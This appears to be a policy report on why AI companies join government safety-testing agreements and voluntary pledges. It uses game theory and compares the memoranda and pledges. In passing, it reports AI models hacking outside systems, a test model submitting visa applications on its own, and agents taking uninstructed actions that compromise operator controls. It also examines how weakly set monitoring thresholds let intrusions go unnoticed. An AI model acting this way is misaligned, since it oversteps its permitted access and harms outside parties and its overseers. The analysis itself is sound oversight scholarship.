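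Weak penalties also make it easier to sign. Suppose the company in the first example sees a 10% chance of such a conflict. If the penalty is 10, it would break the promise and expect to lose 5, which adds 0.5 to the cost of joining. The total is 2.5, still less than 3, so it signs. If the penalty is 60, the expected penalty is 30, more than the 20 it would lose by waiting, so it would keep the promise. That adds 2 to the cost of joining and brings the total to 4, so the company stays out.

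A government that wants a company to sign a promise and keep it therefore has to offer more or threaten more credibly. If signing the stricter promise lowered the chance of the law by four percentage points instead of two, the left side would be 5 and the company would sign after all.

Given the numbers, a long list of signatories is weak evidence that any of them will delay a release. Real companies don't decide everything by expected cost, though, and some executives would keep a promise because they had made it.

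### Influence over standards

A company may join because it expects the forum's methods to become mandatory for everyone. Under its agreement with CAISI, Microsoft will work with NIST on shared frameworks, datasets and procedures for adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately look for misuse and unexpected failures. If regulators later adopt those procedures, Microsoft will already know how to follow them.

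In July 2026, the US government was also in direct talks with AI companies about voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk* quotes a critic who objected that the White House Accord, whose signatories plan to develop standards together, lets companies "define what counts as safety".

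This incentive better explains why companies attend drafting meetings than why they give access to their models. A company can influence a text without letting anyone test its products, and Meta had no confirmed agreement with either institute when its chief executive helped write the Accord. Each company's influence also shrinks as more join, which may be why large consortia generate less excitement than a meeting with the president.

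### Assurance about rivals

A developer that wants to test for longer may fear that a less careful rival will launch first. Whether a forum can help depends on what each company would do if it could trust the others. In the invented payoffs below, Company A's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

| Assurance game | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
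| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A does best by being careful too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B rushes, A does best by rushing too, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Both being careful and both rushing are stable outcomes, but the companies are better off if both are careful.

A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to be careful. If that probability is p, A's average payoff is 4p if it is careful and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, if it rushes. Being careful is better when p is greater than two thirds. A forum can raise A's confidence in B without penalties, through common tests, shared standards or published results.

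Now change one payoff, so that a company that rushes while its rival is careful gets 5 instead of 3.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Rushing is now A's best choice whatever B does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 each, although both could have had 4. More trust makes things worse here, because a careful rival is easier to exploit. An expected penalty of more than 1 for rushing would restore the assurance game, and one of more than 2 would make care the best choice whatever the rival does.

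In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, as Business Today's *‘If it’s not under human control, it’s not worth pursuing’* reported. These statements don't show which table is closer to the AI industry. Companies in an assurance game would make them, but so would companies in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains if its words persuade the others to slow down.

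Amodei also proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to AI systems. This is stronger evidence of good faith than a call for restraint, since a company that planned to cheat would not want outsiders to have that access. A CAISI agreement gives rivals less assurance, because officials see a company's precautions but rivals learn only what somebody publishes.

A forum also has to include the important rivals. The bilateral agreements with CAISI don't cover Moonshot AI. Its Kimi K3 model comes close to the best American models in some areas at a much lower price, according to the Bloomberg report in ChinaTechNews. If American developers fear losing customers to Moonshot, promises from one another would only partly reassure them.

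OpenAI and Anthropic must have had reasons to cooperate with the US institute besides assurance that their rivals would do the same. They signed at the same time, which fits that motive, but they kept cooperating for well over a year before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements. Companies that mainly wanted assurance would have lost interest while rivals stayed out.

### Pressure and conviction

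Officials can put pressure on a company without passing a law by cancelling contracts, restricting exports or criticising it in public. A company may join a voluntary scheme to avoid this. Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, linked the pressure on Meta to officials' growing worries about security and safety. The model counts the harm from staying out as an extra benefit of joining. With b = 1, c = 2 and no law in prospect, a harm greater than 1 is enough to make joining worthwhile.

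The argument works only if joining relieves the pressure, which is doubtful because the Commerce Department's June order affected Anthropic, one of the first two companies to sign. If companies join because of pressure, a holdout should also join late and on undemanding terms. Meta said in June that it hoped to sign soon, which fits that prediction, but there was still no confirmed signature by November.

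Sincere concern is the hardest incentive to test, because a company without it also has reason to claim it. Conduct that costs money is better evidence. On the day of the Accord, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu also noted reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may not have cost it much. The same day, a New York Times report described OpenAI executives dismissing internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

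These reports needn't contradict each other, because executives can worry about a danger in general and still dismiss a particular warning that would slow a product. Sincere concern doesn't always lead executives to support government testing. An executive who fears AI but distrusts the current administration might prefer private evaluators, and one who thinks a careless rival will otherwise win might decide to rush.

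### Stated reasons and lobbying

If companies joined mainly to pre-empt binding rules, those that praise voluntary testing should also resist such rules. The table lists each company's stated reasons for testing or cooperation alongside what it has asked of governments and lawmakers. Daggers mark unconfirmed entries.

| Company | Stated reasons | Position on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside experts find weaknesses and help to fix them | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024†; sought relief from state bills in 2025†; wanted more predictable federal reviews in 2026 |
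| Anthropic | Deep access for testers strengthens its safeguards | Supported SB 53, California's later safety law, in 2025†; called for slower frontier development in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research helps make AI safe and beneficial† | Its leader proposed a regulator in which the industry would have a large say |
| Microsoft | Government expertise, public trust and better test methods | Called for mandatory outside evaluation before release |
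| Meta | Reliability, security and user protection; secure American leadership in AI | Rejected the EU Code over legal uncertainty†; promoted a voluntary accord |

Meta gave its first set of reasons in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). These reasons concern testing in general, so they would apply equally to tests that Meta runs itself.

Pre-emption fits OpenAI's positions of 2024 and 2025 and most of what Meta has done. It doesn't fit Anthropic's support for a California bill. That support is better evidence than a general call for regulation because the bill was close to passing. Google DeepMind's position lies in between. According to the Bloomberg report, Demis Hassabis's proposal resembles Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The brokerage industry runs that authority under government supervision,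 and its rules bind brokers. A similar body for AI would mean real regulation, though companies could hope for milder rules if they helped to write them.

Microsoft makes the strongest demands. *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026) reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, wants governments to make companies get outside evaluations before release and notify victims when AI agents break into their systems. Leong also reports that Satya Nadella considers self-regulation insufficient.

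But Microsoft also has a commercial interest in these demands. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, republished as Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*, Nadella criticised a race in which a few companies capture most of the value of AI. Microsoft had just released a set of low-cost models. In an interview in Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026), Smith said that safety should not be left to one or two entities, and that companies making software to control and monitor AI agents, including Microsoft, were critical too. Strict rules on the most capable models would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Microsoft. If such a law helped Microsoft overall, L in the model would be negative, and making the law less likely would be a reason not to join. Smith's proposals may still be good, but they are weak evidence of conviction.

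A company might also want a law because rules it knows in advance could be cheaper than the unpredictable interventions OpenAI and Anthropic have had to deal with. A Haber reported that the signatories of the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, stressed the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework. In the invented example, suppose that without the law the company would face improvised orders costing it 80. A law costing 100 would then leave it only 20 worse off, so lowering the law's probability by two percentage points would be worth 0.4. The left side falls to 1.4, and the company no longer joins. Erratic government action may therefore weaken pre-emption as a reason to join, even as it increases the fear of staying out.

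### Google, Meta and Microsoft in autumn 2026

The three companies made different choices about the White House Accord and the Paris Call, and they explained them only in part.

Meta reportedly initiated the Accord as well as signing it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relayed reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He discussed it with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before the White House lunch. According to two of Politico's sources, Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

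Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start and that "the whole industry could come to" it. That would explain why it fits on one page and has no penalties or timetable. The Accord also suits a company that wants influence and light regulation, since a company gives up little by signing a text it wrote itself.

Meta does not appear to have explained its absence from the Paris lists. Its rejection of the EU Code a year earlier suggests it is wary of European commitments, and the Paris promises are more awkward for it than the Accord's. Developers promised to set up ways to stop their systems, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported. A company that publishes model weights can't switch off the copies that other people run. But Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs also publish weights,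 and both signed, so publishing weights can't be the whole explanation.

Google's absence is harder to interpret and is not enough to infer its motives. It had signed the EU Code, so it has no general objection to European texts, and it does not appear to have given a reason. Executives from only seven companies took part in the Paris meeting, in person or by video, and Google may not have decided yet.

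Microsoft does not seem to have said why it did not sign the Accord. The remarks by Smith and Nadella suggest that it objected to self-regulation, but the Paris Call is voluntary too, and Microsoft signed it. Governments have more to do under the Paris Call than under the Accord. They promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, partly to give companies legal certainty, and the signatories agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository. That is closer to what Nadella asked for in September, when he wrote that advanced AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*.

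Microsoft's type of business may also explain why it didn't sign. Amazon, whose founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, didn't sign either. Both companies rent out computing power and sell access to other developers' models, so they may have seen the Accord as a matter for the developers. Huang's signature counts against this explanation, because Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker. Microsoft also had another way to follow safety at OpenAI, its most important partner. Smith told Bloomberg that the two companies staff a joint safety board, which helps decide when OpenAI's models are safe to release.

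Smith has been more open about his interest in Britain. He argued that people in Washington don't see London the way they see Brussels, and that the UK could therefore lead on regulation. A company with that view has a good reason to work closely with UK AISI, whatever it thinks of the Accord.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Cooperating on safety research does not guarantee a company the government's goodwill. Anthropic had worked with the US institute since 2024 and had given testers unusually deep access. Yet in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Trump also announced a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government, according to Tom's Hardware. A federal judge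 later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May.

None of this ended the research. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI remained in force while the company was in court against another part of the same government. But the hostility also affected CAISI. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to lead CAISI, but was out of the job after four days. The Washington Post had reported that his ties to Anthropic worried White House officials.

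The Pentagon's conduct is an imperfect test because it is a separate department with its own priorities. The Commerce Department's June order is a better test because CAISI is part of that department and officials there knew Anthropic well. CAISI's familiarity with the safeguards may have made the dispute easier to settle, but that isn't in the available accounts.

Personal and political relations seem to have mattered more than a record of cooperation. When Meta held out, the visible consequence was a series of emails from officials, and Zuckerberg sat beside Trump at the White House lunch in September. Amodei also signed the Accord, but Basu still described him as a "MAGA bogeyman".

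Two companies are too few to show whether joining earns goodwill. Anthropic also had a public quarrel over weapons and a model that alarmed officials, and it might have fared even worse without its agreement. But any goodwill the agreement earned was too narrow to protect the company from the Pentagon or from CAISI's own department.

The dispute is also better evidence of conviction than most company statements. Anthropic risked its government business to keep a limit on how others could use its models. That limit concerned weapons, not testing before release, so it doesn't prove that concern about AI risks led the company to work with CAISI. Still, Anthropic kept working with CAISI when doing so brought little political benefit. It may have valued the testers' findings, or it may have feared that leaving would make a hostile administration more hostile.

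## How taking part in research differs from making a safety commitment

Anthropic could apparently have stopped working with CAISI at any point during its dispute with the Pentagon, but outsiders can't confirm this because neither Anthropic nor CAISI has published their agreement. News reports use "agreement" for scientific partnerships, public promises and contracts, though breaking one may lead to a lawsuit, bad press or no consequences, depending on the kind.

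### Six questions about a promise

Six questions help establish how much a company has committed to: whom it made the promise to, what it promised to do, under what conditions the promise applies, who checks compliance, what happens if the company breaks the promise, and how it can leave.

A company that promises to "work with government testers" could keep its promise by sending one engineer to one meeting. Suppose it instead promises in writing to give UK AISI every new flagship model, with and without safeguards, 30 days before launch. UK AISI may announce publicly that a model has not arrived, and the company must give six months' notice before it stops providing models. A press release could describe both promises in the same words, but outsiders could identify the day the company broke its promise only in the second case.

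The table gives the usual answers separately for participation, research agreements, safety pledges and legal duties. *Participation* means attending meetings, paying into a research fund or lending staff to a working group. A *legal duty* is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce.

| Question | Participation | Research agreement | Safety pledge | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To whom? | Usually nobody | The public body that signs | The public, and often the governments that host the signing | The state, and sometimes people who can sue |
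| To do what? | Contribute time, money or ideas | Exchange access, data, methods or staff time | Develop, test, secure or release models in a certain way | Whatever the law requires, such as filing a report |
| Under what conditions? | As long as the company likes | Those in the text, if any | Often those the company judges to apply | Those in the law, such as a model's size |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The two parties | The company, journalists and sometimes an auditor | A regulator or court |
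| What follows a breach? | There is nothing to breach | Less cooperation, or a legal claim if the agreement is binding | Criticism and lost trust | Fines, orders or damages |
| How can the company leave? | Stay away | Give notice or stop cooperating | Withdraw publicly or let the pledge lapse | Stop the regulated activity |

How binding a promise is doesn't depend on what it covers. A contract can set strict terms on who owns an invention but leave the company free to release whatever it likes, while a pledge without legal force can cover the most dangerous models a company will ever build.

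The answers can also change after companies sign. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence began with no timetable, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) called it a light regulatory approach. In December 2026 the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also wanted the committee that will assess their compliance to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). It is therefore clearer who will check compliance, although the companies set up the committee themselves and nobody has announced a penalty for a breach.

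### What the research agreements contain

Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, has published memoranda with three of the five companies: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025), and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025). In the United States, NIST posted a sample of the cooperative research agreement that members of its consortium sign, and explained the current version in its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

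The texts of CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are not public, and the text of Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI does not appear to be public either. Outsiders have to rely on press releases and what the companies choose to tell them.

The table compares the terms. A dagger marks an entry based on federal law or usual practice and not yet confirmed against the agreement.

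| Subject | Anthropic and UK | OpenAI and UK | Google DeepMind and UK | NIST consortium | CAISI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | No clause | No clause | "Priority technical access" | Members may contribute models | Before and after release; details secret |
| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | Data-protection law applies; nothing on test results | The law protects members' trade secrets† | Secret |
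| Intellectual property | No clause | No clause | No clause | Members normally keep their own staff's inventions and license them free to the government† | Secret |
| Publication | No clause | No clause | No clause | Set wording for public statements; other pieces need clearance | Secret |
| Duration and exit | No clause | No clause | 36 months; no exit clause | Usually written notice† | Secret |
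| Legal status | "Not legally binding" | "Not legally binding" | "Not legally binding" | Binding | Not stated |

The British memoranda are mostly about public services, scientific discovery and economic growth. Safety research takes up one bullet point in Anthropic's memorandum and one section each in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's.

The three companies also promised different things. Anthropic and the ministry "will continue their research collaboration" through UK AISI, which suggests that some earlier arrangement governs the testing. OpenAI's section lists things that the collaboration "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. Because these are only possibilities, it is hard to see how OpenAI could break a commitment by not doing them.

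Google DeepMind's promise is the firmest because it states that the company will provide UK AISI with priority access to its frontier models. But "priority" might mean that UK AISI gets a model before other outsiders do, or that it gets deeper access than they do. The clause doesn't specify a number of days or mention a model's release, and it leaves open whether the testers get versions without safeguards. The memorandum runs for 36 months but isn't legally binding, so either side could stop earlier without facing a claim in court.

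All three memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning they leave any such agreements unchanged. Companies that show testers their known vulnerabilities have probably signed confidentiality terms, which may well be binding. Google DeepMind may also have a further document with UK AISI. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum focused on foundational safety and security research, which sounds much narrower than the text the ministry published the same day. ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research* reported that the work would include joint reports and publications, but the published memorandum has no clause about either.

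Like Britain, Australia has used loose wording. Its memorandum with Anthropic records a "shared understanding and intent" to collaborate (Australian Government, 2026).

Joining the NIST consortium is more formal. Someone with the authority to bind the organisation has to sign the agreement, which must name every employee who takes part, even informally. Under the 2026 version, members may describe the consortium publicly only in a set text, which includes a statement that NIST endorses no product. They may repost NIST's announcements, but they have to send an opinion article to NIST for clearance before publishing it. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who break these rules.

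The clearest restriction in any of these documents is therefore on publicity. It makes sense for NIST, since a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement. But it doesn't restrict the company's models, and NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products through the consortium.

The government can also change the consortium's purpose after a company joins. In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and added innovation and AI adoption to its aims. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, even if they had joined in 2024 to work on safety.

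Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, has a separate partnership with CAISI that appears to rest on a cooperative research agreement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the partners produced 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. Even when a model recognised that a question could be dangerous, it usually answered. Such agreements can produce useful findings about many developers' models, but this one doesn't require those developers to act on them.

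### What is known about the CAISI agreements

NIST's public statements suggest that companies are free to ignore CAISI's results. In 2024 NIST announced that the US institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on "potential safety improvements", and in 2026 it wrote of "voluntary product improvements". Officials would probably have mentioned a right to demand changes if they had obtained one.

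It is less clear whether a company has to offer every new model. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* described the 2024 memoranda as a framework for access, and Sam Altman welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models", which sounds like a standing promise. But a framework can also let the two sides negotiate over each model, and NIST describes the 2026 agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI.

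Three unknown terms would make a large difference: whether CAISI needs a company's consent before it publishes a finding, how much notice, if any, a company must give before leaving, and whether a company must tell CAISI about accidents that happen outside the tests. Until someone publishes the agreements, there isn't enough evidence to claim that they have no force or that they guarantee testing before every release.

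### Four hypothetical cases

If testers warn of a danger and the company releases the model anyway, it breaks no term in the British memoranda, because none of them gives UK AISI a say in release decisions. It doesn't break the published terms of the consortium agreement either, and NIST's wording suggests that the same is true of the CAISI agreements. The company might break a safety pledge if it had promised to hold back models above a certain level of risk. Even then, the company itself would usually decide whether the model had reached that level, and it could disagree with the testers.

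*The company releases a model without offering access.* Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has publicly promised the British government priority access to its models. If it withheld one model, it could argue that priority access never meant access to every model. If it withheld every model for 36 months, it would clearly have broken its promise, though UK AISI still couldn't take it to court. The CAISI agreements may contain secret terms that the release would break.

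By autumn 2026, the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release and then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor the administration had commented when the report appeared. The request might explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, but the report doesn't mention that model. A company contractually bound to give Britain its models might have had to choose between breaking the contract and defying its own government. The companies' loose memoranda spared them that choice, but also let them withhold models from British testers.

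A company could abandon any of the British memoranda without breaking a legal obligation. Google DeepMind would be going back on a stated period of 36 months, while OpenAI and Anthropic never named a period. A consortium member could probably leave by giving written notice, although duties to protect other people's confidential information usually outlast such agreements. The exit terms of the CAISI agreements aren't public. Leaving a research agreement wouldn't cancel a public pledge, so a company that had promised outside testing would need to find another tester or admit that it had dropped the promise.

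None of the British memoranda has a clause on reporting incidents, so a company could share research and still keep quiet about an incident. The closest is Google DeepMind's promise to exchange information on "emerging security risks", but the company could do so in general terms and leave out an embarrassing accident of its own.

American officials contradicted one another within about a week on whether AI companies must report security incidents. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new task force on AI, said that reporting them was a national security duty and not voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that no monitoring or sanctions had been specified. On 16 October NIST and two security agencies issued guidance on incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls.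 The guidance asked developers to voluntarily share such incidents and near misses with the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The next day the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, defended the idea of mandatory reporting, which MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) described as still under consideration.

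The statement of 9 October set out what companies must do, but didn't specify who checks or what happens after a breach. It didn't create a legal duty as defined above. Existing laws may still require companies to report some incidents, including certain cyberattacks, and a company could break those laws while complying with every known term of its research agreements.

That autumn, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. The published documents don't show whether Anthropic reported the incident because of a term in its CAISI agreement, because of a law, or because it thought it should.

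### Whether collaboration commits a company to nothing

Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* said that OpenAI's memorandum with the British government "doesn't tie anyone down" and pointed out that the government was just as free to make a deal with Anthropic. Critics can say the same of research collaboration in general. To do so, they have to assume that the agreements have no legal force, that they don't cover decisions about releasing models, and that a company can ignore or leave them without consequences.

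The British memoranda are not legally binding, as DSIT says both in the documents and in the notes for journalists attached to *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. The consortium agreement is legally binding, and nobody outside can say whether CAISI's agreements are.

The premise about release decisions is the strongest of the three because it holds for all three memoranda and for everything NIST has disclosed about the other agreements. It also matters most to the public, since someone harmed by a dangerous model gains little from knowing that its developer had shared research about the danger.

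The claim that a company can leave a research collaboration without consequences is hard to defend. Defenders of collaboration argue that it creates expectations, working relationships and a record of what the company knew. There is some evidence for each of these effects, but none of them amounts to a promise.

Once a company has given testers access to one model, people notice when it withholds the next. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI made news largely because the institute had tested Mythos 5. Still, Anthropic released the model, and the unmet expectation seems to have done the company little harm beyond some unwelcome coverage. Even that harm is uncertain, because officials in Washington may have wanted Anthropic to withhold the model from the institute, according to the October report.

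Working with CAISI and UK AISI led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix flaws that the two bodies found in their products, although no known term required them to. A memorandum can also lead to business. The British government chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for its main public website, and the company described the project as building on the memorandum of February 2025. Anthropic therefore had business to lose if relations worsened, whether or not the memorandum was legally binding. Google DeepMind's memorandum includes a clause meant to limit this effect, under which taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future bids for government contracts.

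A company's relationship with a government body also depends on the officials it deals with, who may no longer be there for its next model. The director who replaced Collin Burns at CAISI resigned after a few months, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST has since run CAISI on an acting basis. CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

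The most lasting result of taking part in research may be a record of what the company knew. When testers send a developer a dated report of a flaw, its executives can't later claim that nobody told them, and their knowledge of the flaw can also matter in court. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is a public example of such a record, since it includes UK AISI's main finding.

For the public, though, the record is useful only if someone can read it. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could lead officials to alter or suppress findings. A court or a congressional committee might still obtain unpublished reports, but the reports influence a company much less if it expects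 them to stay secret.

Tom's Hardware reported that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. A company that volunteers for a test might therefore help produce evidence that a regulator later uses against it. That would give the collaboration real consequences, but it could also make companies more reluctant to take part.

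As critics point out, the known agreements contain no promise to delay or change a release. The agreements still make a difference, since companies have fixed products because of them. But a company that fixed flaws last year isn't obliged to fix them next year, so those repairs don't amount to a safety commitment.

### Attendance and endorsement

People mistake a company's presence at a scientific meeting for agreement with the meeting's conclusions. The Singapore meeting of April 2025 produced a document with the word "Consensus" in its title, but the document does not necessarily state the position of every company whose researchers attended. A researcher can attend to learn what others are working on, or can argue against a conclusion and lose, and the employer may have approved only the travel.

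Members can help draft a text without agreeing to follow it. Members of one consortium working group gave feedback on the October guidance about AI incidents, but giving feedback didn't commit them to following it. Another group writes early drafts of testing standards, which then go to private standards bodies that can change them. A member may even have joined to argue for weaker wording.

Only a statement from someone with the authority to speak for a company can show that it endorsed a conclusion. Even a chief executive's attendance is weak evidence of endorsement, since Microsoft's went to the White House lunch without signing the Accord.

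Attendance is better evidence of what a company has heard than of what it has agreed to do. If a developer's researchers spent days in Singapore discussing how AI systems might escape human control, its executives would find it hard to claim later that the problem surprised them.

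## What the public pledges of 2023 to 2026 promise

Companies make most of their promises about their models in public pledges. Six texts matter for the five companies: the White House commitments of July 2023, the statement on testing from the Bletchley summit that November, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, a pledge from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, and the Paris Call of November 2026. A later pledge doesn't cancel an earlier one, so a company that signed several should meet the strictest clause in any of them.

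The table compares the texts. A dagger marks a column that still needs checking against the original document.

| | White House, July 2023† | Bletchley, Nov 2023† | Seoul, May 2024† | New Delhi, Feb 2026† | White House Accord, Sept 2026 | Paris Call, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team major new models before release | Work with governments on testing the next generation of models | Assess severe risks before release and, "as appropriate", during training | Improve evaluation across languages and cultures | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and deployment | Build a common framework for evaluation |
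| Outside evaluation | Independent experts take part | Governments have a role; terms of access left open | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | None | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls | Support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | None | Protect unreleased model weights | None | Keep models from hacking other systems; nothing on theft of weights | Incentives "can be used"; no specific promise |
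| Incident reporting | "Work toward" sharing information on risks | None | "Work toward" sharing information on risks | None | None | "Recognize the value" of stronger reporting |
| Stopping development or release | None | None | Withhold a model whose risks stay above the company's own thresholds | None | None | Have mechanisms to shut models down; no rule on when to use them |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named | The company, which reports publicly | Nobody named | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | National authorities, where they have set or recognised standards |
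| By what date | None; lasts until regulation covers the same issues | None | Safety framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None | None at signing; later 31 Dec 2026 and 31 Jan 2027 | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None | None | None | None |

### From red-teaming to thresholds

In July 2023 the companies promised that their own staff and independent experts would red-team major new models before release. The testers would look at biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, bias, and whether a model could copy itself. This promise is fairly firm because the companies didn't qualify the outside testing with "where appropriate".

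The red-teaming promise applies only to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier, and the text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If the frontier is fixed at its 2023 level, the promise covers every flagship model that the five companies now offer, but if it moves as models improve, the promise covers only a model more powerful than any already on the market. With a moving frontier, Meta's Muse Wonder Full might need no outside red-teaming, because it scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on one index of capability. The named examples favour a fixed frontier, but a company that wanted to release a model quickly could argue for a moving one.

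The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff. They could still choose to publish weights, which mattered to Meta. They promised only to "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, so a company could share little and still keep the promise. The commitments run until regulation covers substantially the same issues, so they didn't lapse when President Biden left office.

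People often confuse the Bletchley Declaration, which only countries signed, with the summit's statement on testing. The statement was the British chair's summary of a session that all five companies attended. Under it, governments and companies would work together to test new models before and after release. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presented this as a landmark agreement, but the summary set no date for handing over a model, didn't specify which version testers would get, and didn't require companies to wait for the results before release.

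The Seoul commitments go furthest because they include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company can't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The company first sets the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. It then assesses the model, applies safeguards, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It should take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but it makes all these decisions itself.

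Suppose a company sets a threshold that attackers must not get dangerous biological advice in more than 5% of attempts, and its testers succeed in 8%. The company has to hold the model back unless it can improve the safeguards enough to meet the threshold. But the Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. The company could arguably raise its threshold to 10%, explain why, and release the model with the original safeguards.

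Even so, this is a real restriction, because a company that wants to release a model above its own limit has to break its pledge or publicly loosen the limit. The companies promised much less on outside evaluation. They have to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

In the New Delhi pledge, companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve evaluation in more languages and cultural settings. Evaluation in more languages can help safety, since a safeguard that stops a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in Hindi. But the pledge has no clause on thresholds, security or incidents, so it added little to what the companies had already agreed to in Seoul.

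### The four layers of the White House Accord

The Accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models. Its main clauses, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), set out four layers of control.

Suppose an AI agent in training starts to probe another company's network. At the first layer, the developer's own controls should detect and stop this. At the second, an internal team finds out why the agent got that far and makes sure someone fixes the problem. At the third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. At the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures the company acts on them.

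Several signatories had recently dealt with cases like this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the wording on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Accord covers training as well as deployment, which is useful because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. The testing promises of 2023 concentrated on release.

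The clause on hacking can be read in two ways, though, and nobody has the job of deciding between them. Each company promised robust controls to "ensure that its models do not hack" or enter other systems in unintended ways. If this is a promise about results, a single intrusion after 29 September breaks it, but if the companies promised only to install controls with that aim, one could have ten intrusions and still claim that its controls were robust.

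The auditor also assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer sets an alarm to go off at an agent's hundredth attempt to enter an outside system, and it does, the control has operated as intended, although nobody noticed the first 99 attempts. A good auditor would object to that setting, but the company can keep its promise without asking for the auditor's opinion of it.

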